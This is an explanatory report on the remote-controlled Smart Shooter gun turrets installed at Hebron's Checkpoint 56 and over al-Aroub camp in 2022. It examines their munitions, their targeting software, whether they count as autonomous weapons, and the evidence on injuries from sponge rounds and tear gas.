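# Smart Shooter's remote-controlled guns in Hebron and al-Aroub

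## What was installed in Hebron and al-Aroub, and when?

In September 2022 the Israeli military mounted a remote-controlled gun turret over a checkpoint in the Palestinian city of Hebron. By 6 October two more stood on a guard tower above al-Aroub, a refugee camp a short drive north of the city. Both places are in the West Bank, which Israel has occupied since the 1967 war. Smart Shooter, an Israeli company that makes aiming systems for rifles and other small arms, built the turrets. The soldier who fires one sits elsewhere, watches through its cameras and marks a person as the target. Image-processing software then tracks that person. The army said that the turrets would disperse riots at less risk to everyone and would fire only crowd-control munitions, meaning tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. People in Hebron objected that the army was testing a weapon on them.

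### Hebron, al-Aroub and the violence of 2022

Israeli settlers live in the middle of Hebron. A 1997 agreement divided the city into H1, administered by the Palestinian Authority, which has limited self-rule over Palestinian towns, and H2, which the Israeli military controls and which includes the Old City. About 33,000 Palestinians and 800 settlers live in H2, according to *Automated Apartheid*, Amnesty International's 2023 report on Israeli surveillance. Shuhada Street, once a busy commercial street, runs through H2. In 1994 the settler Baruch Goldstein shot dead 29 worshippers at the nearby Ibrahimi Mosque. Israel then closed the street and eventually allowed only its residents through, according to *Israel Using Palestinians as Lab Rats With AI-Powered Gun at Checkpoint*, a MintPress News article from autumn 2022 that ZNetwork reprinted.

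Checkpoint 56 separates Shuhada Street from Bab al-Zawiya, a neighbourhood in H1. Palestinians on the H2 side go through its turnstiles to reach work, schools, shops and doctors, while settlers use other roads. Issa Amro, a Hebron activist who founded Youth Against Settlements and passes through the checkpoint daily, told MintPress that around 300 families use it every day. In May 2022, before any gun was installed, Amnesty's researchers counted at least 24 cameras and other sensors on the checkpoint. Soldiers who served in Hebron have described a face-recognition system there that can bring up a Palestinian's record before they show an identity card. The press reports on the turret do not connect it to that system.

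Al-Aroub is a crowded hillside camp on the road between Bethlehem and Hebron. In a report of 16 November 2022, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank*, the Associated Press described young men there throwing stones and firebombs at soldiers. A student told its reporters that soldiers stormed the camp and clashes broke out almost every night. The AP called 2022 the deadliest year in the West Bank since 2006. Palestinian attackers had killed 19 people inside Israel that spring, and the army stepped up its arrest raids in response. By mid-November, the violence had killed more than 130 Palestinians that year, and recent attacks had killed at least 10 Israelis.

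### The weapon and what it fires

A remote weapon station is a gun on a motorised mount with cameras, which an operator aims and fires from another place. By 2022, the United States had used such guns in Iraq, South Korea had put them along its border with North Korea, and some Syrian rebel groups had them. Israel already had them along the Gaza fence, and those guns fire live ammunition.

Smart Shooter told The Register, a technology news site, that the turrets in the West Bank are its SMASH Hopper, according to Vumetric's *Israel sets robotic target-tracking turrets in the West Bank* (2022), which reposts the site's story of 18 November. The company had unveiled the Hopper on 21 July 2020. Yaakov Lappin's *Smart Shooter announces lightweight remote weapon station*, written for the defence publisher Janes, describes a 15-kilogram mount that holds an assault rifle, with day and night cameras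 and a cable or wireless link to a command system. Reporters for Vice's *Israel Deploys AI-Powered Turret in the West Bank* could not find the Hebron turret on Smart Shooter's website, though they found two other turrets there, both built to take an assault rifle. A Hopper converted to launch crowd-control rounds would explain the difference, but that is a guess, because neither the company nor the army seems to have described such a conversion.

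The munitions are ordinary ones that soldiers and police also fire by hand. Tear gas is a chemical irritant that burns the eyes, throat and lungs. It drifts, so it reaches people in their houses as well as the person the soldier aimed at. A stun grenade is meant to disorient people with a flash and a very loud bang. A sponge-tipped bullet is a thick plastic projectile with a foam nose, designed to hit hard without piercing the skin. The army calls all of these "non-lethal", although sponge-tipped bullets have blinded some people and killed others.

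### From September to November 2022

The Israeli daily Haaretz first reported the installation on 24 September. Its article, reproduced in full on the website of the French academics' association AURDIP as *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint*, placed the turret on Shuhada Street, above a roadblock where demonstrators and soldiers had often clashed. The system was at the pilot stage. An army spokesman told the paper that the military was "examining the possibility" of using remotely controlled systems for approved methods of crowd dispersal, to prepare better for "confronting people disrupting order". The spokesman said this did not include live fire. Amro disputed the need for the system, telling MintPress that the checkpoint already had plenty of fences, doors and gates, and that there was no violence there.

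Other outlets narrow the date a little. Israel National News, citing Haaretz, wrote that the army had installed the system "last week", which suggests mid-September. The New Arab's *Israel installs remote-controlled weapons system at Hebron checkpoint, alarming Palestinians* (2022) was published later, on 26 September, with a photograph credited to Amro and his group.

Haaretz also wrote that Hebron was the only place in the West Bank with the system. If so, the guns at al-Aroub were installed within the next twelve days, because on 6 October the Associated Press photographer Mahmoud Illean photographed two of them on the camp's guard tower, among surveillance cameras.

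The next day the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) published its fullest account, *New Remote-Controlled System for Non-Lethal Means* (2022), which does not mention al-Aroub. The IDF said that operational, technical, health and legal bodies had reviewed the system and cleared it for use "in certain contexts", but that possible locations were "still being examined" and would each need separate approval. It said the system in Hebron was "not being used operationally at this stage".

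This is hard to reconcile with the photograph from the day before. The army may have meant only that it had not yet given formal permission to fire, since a gun can be mounted on a tower weeks before anyone is allowed to use it. That explanation fits Hebron, but it fits poorly with al-Aroub, where residents were soon describing guns in regular use. On 17 October, Euronews reporter Roselyne Min quoted Kamal Abu Hishesh, a 19-year-old who lives beneath the tower, in *Israel deploys AI-powered robot guns that can track targets*. He said that he had seen the weapon fire several times, that its tear gas could reach the far end of the camp, and that he had videos. Either the army approved al-Aroub within ten days of saying that it was still looking at sites, or the guns there were already firing when it said so, and the public record does not show which.

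The Associated Press report of 16 November brought the story international attention but confused the order of events. After describing the al-Aroub turrets, it said that the military had also placed "the robots" in Hebron "about a month ago", or in mid-October. The September article in Haaretz and Amro's photograph show that the system was there earlier. The army told the Associated Press that it was still testing the system and declined to discuss plans for other parts of the West Bank.

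### The conflict over munitions

Haaretz first reported that the Hebron turret could fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets. After the article appeared, the army clarified that it would use only sponge-tipped bullets during the pilot. The MintPress article that ZNetwork reprinted made the stronger claim that the device was "only capable of" firing these bullets, but the army had not denied that the turret could also fire stun grenades and tear gas.

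The army's public statements soon departed from the narrower promise. On 7 October the IDF mentioned sponge-tipped rounds only as an example of what the system could fire. On 17 October the army again gave Euronews the full list of three, and in November it named both sponge-tipped bullets and tear gas to the Associated Press.

By then people in al-Aroub talked mainly about tear gas. Residents said the turrets had repeatedly drenched the camp in it. "We don't open the window, we don't open the door," the shopkeeper Hussein al-Muzyeen told the agency. The army set its sponge-only limit when Hebron had the only reported turret, and it does not appear to have extended the limit to the camp, so the gas did not strictly break the army's word. But anyone who read the clarification in late September would have expected a trial without gas.

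The residents' basic claim is not really in dispute, since the army itself listed tear gas among the turrets' munitions. But there is no count of how often the turrets fired, or at whom. The accounts come from a handful of people, and the army has released no firing log to check them against. There is even less information about Hebron. The accounts of guns that fire without warning and coat hillsides in gas come from the Associated Press report, where all of them are from al-Aroub, though Vumetric's text reads as if people in Hebron had given them too. Amro feared that soldiers might misuse the Hebron turret or that someone might hack it. The autumn reports contain no account of it hitting anyone.

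### Bethlehem: a possible third site and an earlier device

In June 2023, Human Rights Watch's *Palestinian Forum Highlights Threats of Autonomous Weapons* named Hebron and Bethlehem as the sites of the Smart Shooter turrets, under a photograph of the guns at al-Aroub. The simplest explanation is that Bethlehem was a mistake for al-Aroub, since the camp lies between the two cities. But it could also refer to a turret at the Aida refugee camp in Bethlehem. Who Profits, an Israeli research centre that tracks companies with business in the occupied territories, lists three locations in its profile of Smart Shooter: Checkpoint 56, al-Aroub, and a military watchtower over Aida. The profile gives no date for the Aida turret, and the news reports from autumn 2022 do not mention one, so the army could have added it later. Without a dated report or photograph, the evidence for the Aida turret is weaker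 than for the other two locations.

The army had installed a similar device in Bethlehem eight years earlier. In spring 2014 it put a remote-controlled device with a camera on top of the separation wall, the barrier Israel has built in and around the West Bank, near where most of the local protests took place. The device sprayed "skunk" water, a putrid-smelling liquid. Runners in that year's Palestine Marathon said that it turned on its axis and followed them as they passed, according to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army installs new, remote-controlled weapon atop separation wall*. An army source told the magazine that the Border Police would control it.

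The army gave conflicting answers about what the device could fire. It told +972 that the device could launch "water, tear gas grenades, etc." but no live ammunition. Then, on 22 April, it told the Israeli human-rights group B'Tselem that the device could fire only water, not tear gas. In Hebron, too, the army gave a shorter list of munitions after reporters had published a longer one. The press office may simply not have known the equipment well, but these changes are a reason to treat any single army statement about what the weapons can fire as provisional. The army did not answer +972's questions about why it had installed the device or whether more would follow.

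The 2014 device aimed water at a crowd, while the 2022 turrets were built to follow one person in it. In between, in 2018, the army began dropping tear gas from drones on demonstrators in Gaza, and by 2021 the police were using such drones against demonstrators inside Israel. Many of the crowd-control weapons that police use in Israel, including sponge-tipped bullets, were first used by the military on Palestinians in the occupied territories, according to *The Gaza Strip and Israel*, a case study of the drones by the International Network of Civil Liberties Organizations and Physicians for Human Rights.

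### The checkpoint since 2023

The army does not appear to have published any results from the pilot in English, Hebrew or Arabic. It may have evaluated the pilot internally, but the public does not know how many rounds the turrets fired, whether they hit the people soldiers had marked, or what injuries followed. The army has not announced that the pilot is over.

Checkpoint 56 has become harder to pass. In August 2023 the UN's humanitarian office (OCHA) counted 80 obstacles, including 28 permanently staffed checkpoints, that cut part of H2 off from the rest of Hebron (*Movement and Access in the West Bank*, 2023). Since the war in Gaza began in October 2023, Palestinians living in the restricted part of H2 have been able to use its three main checkpoints only between 7 a.m. and 8 p.m. In late November 2025 soldiers closed Checkpoint 56 to people entering Shuhada Street for six to nine hours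 a day, according to OCHA's *Humanitarian Situation Update #343* (2025). About 800 residents had to take long detours home, and the pupils and teachers of a nearby school had to detour through another checkpoint and an olive grove that settlers frequent. That same week the army kept road gates shut across the Hebron area, isolating al-Aroub.

Neither UN document mentions the turrets. The Who Profits profile describes them in the present tense and covers events up to February 2024, but it cites no inspection of the sites. It is therefore uncertain whether the guns are still in place at the checkpoint and the camp.

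## How does the gun aim and fire, and what does the soldier decide?

According to Smart Shooter's product literature and the few direct accounts of the turrets in Hebron and al-Aroub, a soldier picks the person and presses the trigger, while software aims the gun and times the shot. The only direct accounts are short remarks by the army, residents and Michal Mor, Smart Shooter's chief executive. Neither the army nor the company has published a manual for the turrets, so the detail comes from brochures, patents and interviews about SMASH, the company's family of fire-control systems. These systems use sensors and software to work out where a weapon must point, and when it should fire, to hit a target.

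### The SMASH Hopper

The Hopper carries a SMASH sight on its rifle. It weighed 15 kilograms at launch, according to Smart Shooter's 2020 press release, which The War Zone's *This Portable Remote Weapon Turret Is Right Out Of Call Of Duty* reproduces. By March 2024, the company's brochure, *SMASH HOPPER* (2024), listed the weight as "up to 25 Kg". The brochure does not explain the difference, which may depend on whether the battery and tripod are included. The station can be mounted on a tripod, a fixed mast, a light vehicle or a boat, according to the Smart Shooter product page, and a company source told Lappin that a medium-sized ground robot could also carry it.

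According to Smart Shooter's *SMASH HOPPER* brochure of December 2024, the standard model can lock on to, track and shoot ground targets at up to 500 metres by day and 200 metres in low light. A model with better night vision reaches 800 metres by day and 500 metres at night. These ranges are for rifle bullets, and the brochures list only 5.56 mm and 7.62 mm rifles. Sponge-tipped rounds have an effective range of about 40 metres, so the published ranges are a poor guide to the West Bank turrets.

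However, in January 2022, eight months before the Hebron turret appeared, Smart Shooter unveiled a drone mount that could carry a 40 mm grenade launcher aimed through a SMASH sight, as Lappin and Binnie (2022) reported for Janes. Soldiers fire sponge-tipped rounds from 40 mm launchers, so the mount makes it more plausible that the company converted a Hopper to fire them, but does not prove it.

### From camera image to shot

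An engagement begins with the cameras. Smart Shooter advertises "automatic scanning and target detection" for the Hopper, and Wasserbly (2023) reports that the rifle version's software finds a target in the sight's field of view and draws a box around it. The machine can therefore suggest targets, but it is unclear whether it does so in the West Bank. Mor told the Associated Press that soldiers in a place like al-Aroub can monitor specific people in a crowd, which could simply mean watching them on a screen.

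The soldier then chooses a person and locks on, which means marking that person as the target so that the software follows them from one camera image to the next. On the newest rifle sight, the shooter locks on by pressing and releasing a button, according to a diagram in Smart Shooter's *SMASH 3000* (2026). Mor said in Globes' *Bringing air force precision fire to light weapons*, an interview from March 2026, that soldiers nicknamed the system "Fruit Ninja", after a video game, because they had to swipe over the target. Speaking about the turrets themselves, Mor told the AP that the gun requires a human to select both the target and the munition, and that soldiers can lock it onto specific parts of the body. The soldiers operating the turrets sat inside the guard tower at al-Aroub, according to the Los Angeles Times, and were "off-site" in Hebron, according to Israel National News.

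After the lock, the machine takes over the aiming. The software needs the range to the target, the distance the round will fall on the way (the drop) and the distance the person will move before it arrives (the lead). Describing the West Bank system to the AP, Mor mentioned wind speed, distance and velocity. How the turrets measure distance is not public, though one rifle model, the SMASH AD, uses a laser rangefinder. The Hopper remote station uses the same fire control as the rifle sight, but its motors can also swing the barrel towards the target, which a shooter with a rifle has to do by hand.

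The gun does not necessarily fire when the soldier presses the trigger. In a web post about hostage-takers, Smart Shooter explains that the shooter "commits and pulls the trigger", after which the computer picks the best moment to fire. In a patent listed by USPTO.report, the operator likewise keeps aiming until a "firing processor" determines that the round will hit the locked target. The Hopper's calculated probability of a hit must reach a threshold the operator has set, according to Defence Blog's *Israel buys more Smart Shooter's AI-guided weapon station* (2026). The AP's report on the West Bank turrets is less specific, but it also describes the system as firing only after the algorithms have made their assessment.

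Neither Smart Shooter nor the army has said whether a soldier must hold the turret's trigger until it fires or only press a button once, or how long the delay before the shot can last. With the SMASH AD, the user "pulls and holds the trigger" until the software releases the round, according to Smart Shooter's *ONE SHOT* product page. The user can presumably call off the shot by letting go, for instance if a child runs into view. The AP wrote that soldiers in the tower fire "at a touch of a button". If one touch commits the turret to firing, the soldier may be unable to call off the shot during the delay.

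Smart Shooter has also patented a form of this delay for less-lethal weapons. According to the patent abstract on IPqwery, the software sets a "safety line" in the scene and marks permitted aiming regions below it on the person it has locked onto. It then blocks any shot that it predicts will land elsewhere. Gunclaims (2026) dates the US patent to 3 February 2026. The army said in 2022 that the turrets let soldiers aim at "less sensitive" parts of the body, which is a similar idea, but there is no evidence that the turrets use the patented method.

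### A worked example

Suppose a person 40 metres away walks straight across the line of fire at 1.5 metres per second. The calculation below is illustrative and ignores air drag. Neither the army nor Smart Shooter has named the sponge round the turrets fire, so the speeds are those of two American products. Combined Systems' *40MM Sponge, Smokeless, Spin Stabilized* (2021) gives a speed of 240 to 260 feet per second, with a midpoint of about 76 metres per second. A lighter round, described in Defense Technology's *40MM eXact iMpact Sponge Round* (2022), leaves the barrel at 105 metres per second.

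A round travelling at 76 metres per second takes 40 ÷ 76 = 0.53 seconds to cover 40 metres. In that time, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 1.5 × 0.53 = 0.79 metres, and gravity pulls the round down by ½ × 9.8 × 0.53², or about 1.4 metres.

| Projectile | Speed | Flight time over 40 m | Person moves | Round drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge round (Combined Systems) | 76 m/s | 0.53 s | 79 cm | 1.4 m |
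| Sponge round (Defense Technology) | 105 m/s | 0.38 s | 57 cm | 71 cm |
| Rifle bullet | 900 m/s | 0.04 s | 7 cm | 1 cm |

To hit this walker with the slower sponge round, the gun has to point about two degrees above them and one degree ahead. A soldier firing by hand has to guess both corrections, but software can calculate them from a steady track. The Hopper's mount can turn at 20 degrees per second, easily fast enough to follow the walker, who crosses its view at about 2.

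The software also needs an accurate range. If it put the walker at 45 metres instead of 40, the slower round would arrive about 17 centimetres too high, enough to hit the throat instead of the upper chest. The same error with a rifle bullet would shift the impact by about a millimetre. Real sponge rounds also slow down in the air, so they take longer to arrive. An older US Army round slows to 61 metres per second (200 feet per second) at 50 metres, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

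No fire-control system can correct for what happens after the round leaves the barrel. If the walker stops as the gun fires, the slower round passes 79 centimetres in front of them, and if they turn round and walk back, it misses by about 1.6 metres. Somebody else may be standing in the round's path, or may step into it during the half-second of flight.

Rounds also scatter, even when the aim is perfect. In slides from 2015 published by the NDIA, a US defence-industry association, the presenter warned about weapons whose shots spread widely up and down. Setting the sights to the middle of the spread sends half the shots high, with a large risk of hits to the neck, face and head. The presenter recommended setting the sights by the highest impacts instead, which lowers the whole group on the body but does not make it tighter.

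### Can a bystander be hit?

Mor made a much stronger claim to Min of Euronews, saying that once the soldier has locked on and pulled the trigger, the system fires only at the "legitimate target", so "none of the bystanders can be hit".

This is partly credible, because a gun that waits for a good alignment should avoid many of the misses that come from a shaking hand or from misjudging how far ahead of a moving target to aim. But the published accounts of SMASH describe a check that the round will hit the marked person, not a check that nobody else is about to cross its path. In a crowd, someone could move into the path of a sponge round in half a second.

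Mor may have been thinking of live ammunition, since her example was a "terrorist" among civilians. At 40 metres, a bullet leaves almost no time for anyone to move. But the claim is too strong for rifles as well. At 500 metres, the standard Hopper's advertised daytime range, a bullet travelling at 900 metres per second takes 0.56 seconds to arrive even without drag, which is slightly longer than the sponge round takes to travel 40 metres.

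The claim makes no sense for tear gas, which drifts however precisely the canister lands. The army told the AP something more modest and easier to defend, that the system "reduces the likelihood of inaccurate fire". Whether more accurate fire means fewer injuries also depends on whom soldiers choose to shoot and how often.

The software also cannot establish that a target is "legitimate". In the published descriptions, it follows whomever the soldier has marked, so if the soldier marks the wrong person, it will help to hit that person.

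### Is the turret an autonomous weapon?

The usual definitions of an autonomous weapon depend on what the human operator still has to do, and much less on how sophisticated the technology is, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes of the American definitions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts a landmine as a crude autonomous weapon, even though it contains no AI, because the victim's step sets it off. Reporters called the turrets "robotic" and "AI-powered", but those words don't specify what the soldier decides.

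The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after someone activates it. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle, so the user does not know in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when and where.

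By this definition the turret, as Mor and the AP describe it, is not autonomous, because the soldier picks out a particular person before the gun fires. The ICRC also states that autonomy in "locking on" to targets defined beforehand does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. The soldier gives up control of the exact moment of firing, but that alone does not mean the gun chooses the target. The classification has limited legal weight here because the ICRC's paper covers warfare and explicitly excludes law enforcement, which normally includes crowd control.

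The American definition leads to the same answer. It does not bind Israel, but it is unusually specific about what a machine may do. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. It may find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator and even control the "timing of when to fire", provided the operator decides which targets to engage. SMASH closely matches this description of a semi-autonomous weapon.

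On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The deadline passed in early September, and the department does not appear to have published a new version.

Mor says that soldiers "always have a man in the loop making the decision regarding the legitimate target". A human in the loop means that a person must decide on each use of force before the weapon fires. Kamal Abu Hishesh, the al-Aroub resident, told Euronews that a soldier "presses a button or something" and then the gun "fires by itself". He could not see the controls, so his account is weak evidence about the software, but it fits a human command followed by automatic aiming and firing. He was complaining about how little effort shooting now takes, and having a human in the loop does not address that complaint.

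*Israel Deploys AI-Controlled Machine Gun at Hebron Checkpoint*, an entry in an online incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), leaves out the soldier and summarises the gun as a system that "autonomously tracks and fires at targets". The text is labelled "AI generated" and carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. It offers no technical evidence that the system acts autonomously, and it should not count as a finding by the OECD or as an independent source against Mor.

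### The "Automatic & Manual" setting

Smart Shooter's *SMASH HOPPER 5000*, a brochure from May 2026, lists a "dual-mode target engagement cycle: Automatic & Manual" as a key feature. Both 2024 brochures contain the same phrase. The company does not define either mode.

The more likely meaning is that in automatic mode the software times the shot after the operator pulls the trigger, while in manual mode the gun fires as soon as the operator pulls it. This would match the company's February 2022 statement that SMASH works "automatically, not autonomously" (Lappin, 2022), and the claim to Janes at the Hopper's launch that software and hardware safeguards allow only the operator to fire the gun. In the Globes interview, Mor again said of the company's sights that "this is not an autonomous system".

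But "engagement cycle" could also cover everything from detection to firing, without a person in between. The Hopper is partly a weapon against small drones, which leave little time for human decisions, so a buyer might well want such a mode. The brochure neither confirms nor rules out that one exists. It is also weaker evidence about the West Bank, because it advertises rifle stations sold years after the army installed its crowd-control turrets.

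If the Hopper did have a fully automatic mode, it would be harder to classify, even if soldiers never used that mode. The American directive covers any weapon that "can" select and engage targets alone. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, reads it more narrowly, so that the weapon must be both able and authorised to do so. It adds that militaries already field some weapons as semi-autonomous only because their own rules require it. On that reading, a standing order to keep the Hopper in manual mode would be enough to keep it out of the autonomous category, and changing the order could put it in.

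## Does the turret reduce harm or make abuse easier?

The army and Smart Shooter argue that the turrets make clashes safer for Palestinians as well as for soldiers. Soldiers in a guard tower or an off-site control post are hard to hit with a stone or a firebomb, so they have less reason to shoot out of fear. In the Associated Press report that the Los Angeles Times ran, Mor said that the system reduces casualties by keeping soldiers away from the violence, and that more accurate shots limit collateral damage. The army said that soldiers could aim at "less sensitive" parts of the body and avoid hitting bystanders, and that the technology improved supervision of their actions.

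Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper and now vice president of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the agency that automated systems could reduce violence because they have no emotions and aim better. But he was speaking of such systems in general and offered no evidence about Hebron or al-Aroub. The army does not appear to have published any either, such as a count of injuries at the two sites before and after the guns arrived.

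### The gun and the occupation

Some of the criticism would also apply to a soldier at the checkpoint with a hand-held launcher. Dror Sadot, a spokeswoman for B'Tselem, accused Israel of using technology "as a means to control the civil population", which is mainly an objection to the occupation. Someone who thinks soldiers should not be on Shuhada Street at all has little reason to care how accurate their gun is. Sadot also said that sponge bullets can cause extreme pain and even kill, which is true whether soldiers fire them from a hand-held launcher or a turret.

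Other objections are about the turret itself. Omar Shakir, then Israel and Palestine director at Human Rights Watch, told Min that the technology removes some of "the kind of human judgment necessary to police" a complex situation. He also spoke of "digital dehumanization", campaigners' term for reducing people to data that machines then act on. Issa Amro worried that the gun might malfunction or be hacked. Residents of al-Aroub complained that the guns fired without warning, and faster than soldiers could. Better aim and greater distance could address such objections, if they work as the army says.

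### Does distance make soldiers more restrained?

Some evidence supports the army's view that a calmer shooter is safer. *Lethal in Disguise 2* (2022), a report on crowd-control weapons by the International Network of Civil Liberties Organizations (INCLO) and Physicians for Human Rights, cites an experiment with a compressed-air launcher in which stress made shooters significantly less accurate. A soldier who sits behind a wall and leaves the aiming to software should avoid much of that error.

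The turret could also save lives if soldiers used it where they would otherwise have fired rifles. *Crowd Control* (2013), by Sarit Michaeli of B'Tselem, reports that security forces responding to stone-throwing in the West Bank killed at least 46 Palestinians with live ammunition between 2005 and January 2013. Over the same years, rubber-coated metal bullets killed six people there, and tear-gas canisters fired directly at people killed two. Even Omega Research Foundation and Amnesty International, which campaign against the misuse of crowd-control weapons, accept in their study *My Eye Exploded* (2024) that accurate single projectiles can prevent deaths and injuries when police use them lawfully instead of firearms.

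But the army has not said that soldiers near the turrets would leave their rifles behind or go on fewer raids. Kamal Abu Hishesh, the student who lives under the al-Aroub tower, described soldiers storming the camp almost every night while the gun fired gas up and down the hill. If his account is right, the turret was supporting the raids. The argument about distance applied only to the soldier operating the gun, because those in the streets were still within reach of stones.

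Distance also has drawbacks. In a chapter that covers both the Hebron gun and drones that drop tear gas, INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights argue that officers who are not on the scene lose context they need to judge how much force to use, and get little feedback on what their shots have done. Protesters also can't talk to them, so a tense situation may be harder to calm. The two groups were writing mainly about drones, and the comparison fits Hebron, where the operator was reportedly off-site, better than al-Aroub, where soldiers sat in the tower beneath the guns. A good camera might show a soldier more than they could see from behind a riot shield and through tear gas, but it would not let them hear someone explain that they are only trying to get home.

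Abu Hishesh complained that the gun fires "without any difficulty from the soldier". Ease matters because the total harm depends on how many rounds soldiers fire as well as where each one lands. As an illustration, if one hand-fired sponge round in 100 hit somebody in the head and the turret reduced that to one in 300, soldiers who fired three times as many rounds would still hit the same number of people in the head. Without a count of rounds, nobody outside the army can tell whether that happened.

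### Would better aim prevent the injuries?

Michaeli accepted part of the army's case nearly a decade before the turrets arrived. She wrote that sponge rounds are more accurate than rubber-coated bullets, so the shooter can aim at less sensitive parts of the body, and that they do less damage when officers follow the safety instructions. Later evidence from East Jerusalem shows the harm done when officers did not follow them.

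In July 2014 police in East Jerusalem began using a black sponge-tipped bullet twice as heavy and hard as the blue one it replaced. The Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI) collected testimonies from 30 people injured by sponge bullets between then and February 2016. More than 12 residents had lost an eye, about half of them children, according to ACRI's *Injuries caused by sponge bullets in East Jerusalem* (2016). A 16-year-old, Muhammad Sunqrat, died after a bullet struck his head. Figures ACRI obtained through a freedom-of-information request show that police fired 57,000 sponge bullets in two years, mostly in East Jerusalem. That is roughly one lost eye for every 4,000 to 5,000 rounds, though the true rate may be higher because ACRI collected testimonies rather than surveying the population.

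A wider count is less certain. ACRI (2015) reported that 1,003 Palestinians in East Jerusalem needed medical treatment for sponge bullet injuries between June and December 2014. Of these, 144 were taken to hospital, and at least 47 had been hit in the upper body. The numbers came from the UN's humanitarian office, which listed the weapon only as "rubber bullets". ACRI inferred that these were sponge rounds because Israeli law prohibits rubber-coated bullets in Jerusalem and it had found no sign of police using them there. The inference is reasonable, but some cases could be misclassified.

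Sponge rounds have also killed in the West Bank outside Jerusalem. In 2016 Israeli forces fatally shot 10-year-old Muhyee Tabakhi in the chest with one during clashes in al-Ram, according to *Sponge-tipped bullet fired by Israeli forces blinds boy in left eye* by Defense for Children International – Palestine (DCIP). DCIP's *Palestinian 10-year-old boy killed near East Jerusalem* (2016) reports that the group had by then documented 18 upper-body injuries to Palestinian children from crowd-control weapons of all kinds since October 2015.

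The East Jerusalem cases are a better guide than worldwide totals to what the turrets' sponge rounds could do, although the army has not said whether the turrets fire anything like the black bullet. The medical reviews in *Lethal in Disguise 2* and its predecessor found 4,174 people injured by impact projectiles and 65 killed, but those totals cover everything from foam rounds to shotgun pellets. All 12 deaths in the newer set of studies involved metal projectiles, and shots that scatter many pellets caused 82% of the casualties.

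The turret's better aim would have helped prevent such injuries if an officer aimed at a thigh and hit a face, but it cannot correct bad decisions about whom to shoot. Michaeli describes police shooting a woman who had her back to them, a man who was filming outside his shop, children, and people who were only arguing with officers. In some cases, police fired at faces and torsos from extremely close range. A six-year-old in ACRI's records lost an eye as he got off a school bus, and the account does not establish whether the officer was aiming at him.

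### The rules for sponge rounds

According to Michaeli, Israeli police rules allow officers to fire sponge rounds only at violent disturbances that may cause injury or property damage, and only if milder means have failed or the circumstances rule them out. Officers must stop once the need has passed. ACRI reports that the rules also forbid shooting at minors or aiming at the upper body. Nothing in the published descriptions of SMASH suggests that it can tell a 13-year-old from an adult, so the soldier would have to judge age from a camera image to follow the rule on minors.

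The danger also depends on distance. According to Michaeli, the manufacturer of the round that police were using in 2013 gave a permissible range of 2 to 50 metres and an optimal range of 5 to 36. INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights put the minimum for sponge rounds at 10 to 15 metres. The Hebron gun stands over a roadblock that people walk through, so some must pass close to it. The army has not said whether the turret blocks shots below a minimum distance. Even a minimum would not remove the danger. *Risks and regulation of rubber scattershot in Switzerland*, a medical review, notes that supposedly safe minimum distances did not prevent devastating eye injuries in Israel or Chile, and that no projectile energy is known to be safe for the eye.

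These are police rules, but soldiers operate the turrets. In 2013 the army told B'Tselem that it had not yet examined the police's sponge bullets and that its own riot-control procedures were classified. By May 2015 a similar round was due to enter army service in the West Bank, according to +972 Magazine. The army has since said that health and legal bodies reviewed the turret system, but it has not published the firing instructions, so Hebron residents cannot check whether a particular shot broke them.

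### Tear gas over a refugee camp

Accurate aim is least useful with tear gas, the munition that residents of al-Aroub complained about most. Michaeli writes that Israeli orders forbid firing aluminium gas canisters directly at demonstrators because the canisters can kill. A gun that locks onto a person is well suited to firing sponge rounds, but using the lock to fire a canister at that person would violate those orders. The army has not explained how soldiers aim the turrets when they fire gas.

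The spread of tear gas is another problem in crowded areas. Police procedure prohibits tear gas in densely populated areas, according to Michaeli, and a military document that B'Tselem obtained prohibits using launchers that fire salvos of gas grenades there. The army replied that it knew of no such document but did not publicly cite another rule, so it is unclear what rule, if any, limited the gas that the turrets fired over al-Aroub. The crowded hillside camp appears to be the kind of place that the police rule is meant to protect.

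The gas can do serious harm, especially to children, older people and anyone with a breathing disorder. B'Tselem documented six Palestinians who died between 2000 and 2013 after inhaling large quantities, though Michaeli cautions that it is difficult to prove that gas was the only cause. *Health impacts of chemical irritants used for crowd control*, a systematic review of the medical literature, concludes that severe injuries are not rare, but it gives no injury rate because nobody knew how many people had been exposed. The number of people exposed in al-Aroub is also unknown, so the rate there cannot be calculated either.

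People in two refugee camps near Bethlehem suffered repeated heavy exposure to tear gas years before the turret was installed, according to INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights' *Residents of refugee camps outside Bethlehem suffer repeated high levels of exposure*. An undated report by the news site IMEMC describes soldiers in the tower at al-Aroub's entrance firing gas bombs, and does not mention a remote-controlled gun. Most of the complaint about gas is therefore about how the army polices the camp, though the turret may have added the speed and reach that Abu Hishesh described.

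The lack of warning would be easier to fix, because a soldier could call out over a loudspeaker before firing. This objection is therefore more about how the army used the guns than about the guns themselves. The lack of warning would still matter to someone walking home, because a person can see a soldier raise a launcher, but it is much harder to tell when a gun that is always pointing somewhere is about to fire.

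### Who supervises the operator?

Better supervision should be the easiest of the army's claims to prove. A weapon with cameras and a computer could record who fired, what the operator saw and whom they had marked. A commander could review the video afterwards, whereas it is hard to review a shot that a soldier fires from a launcher in an alley. But the army has not said what the turrets record, how long it keeps the recordings or who can see them.

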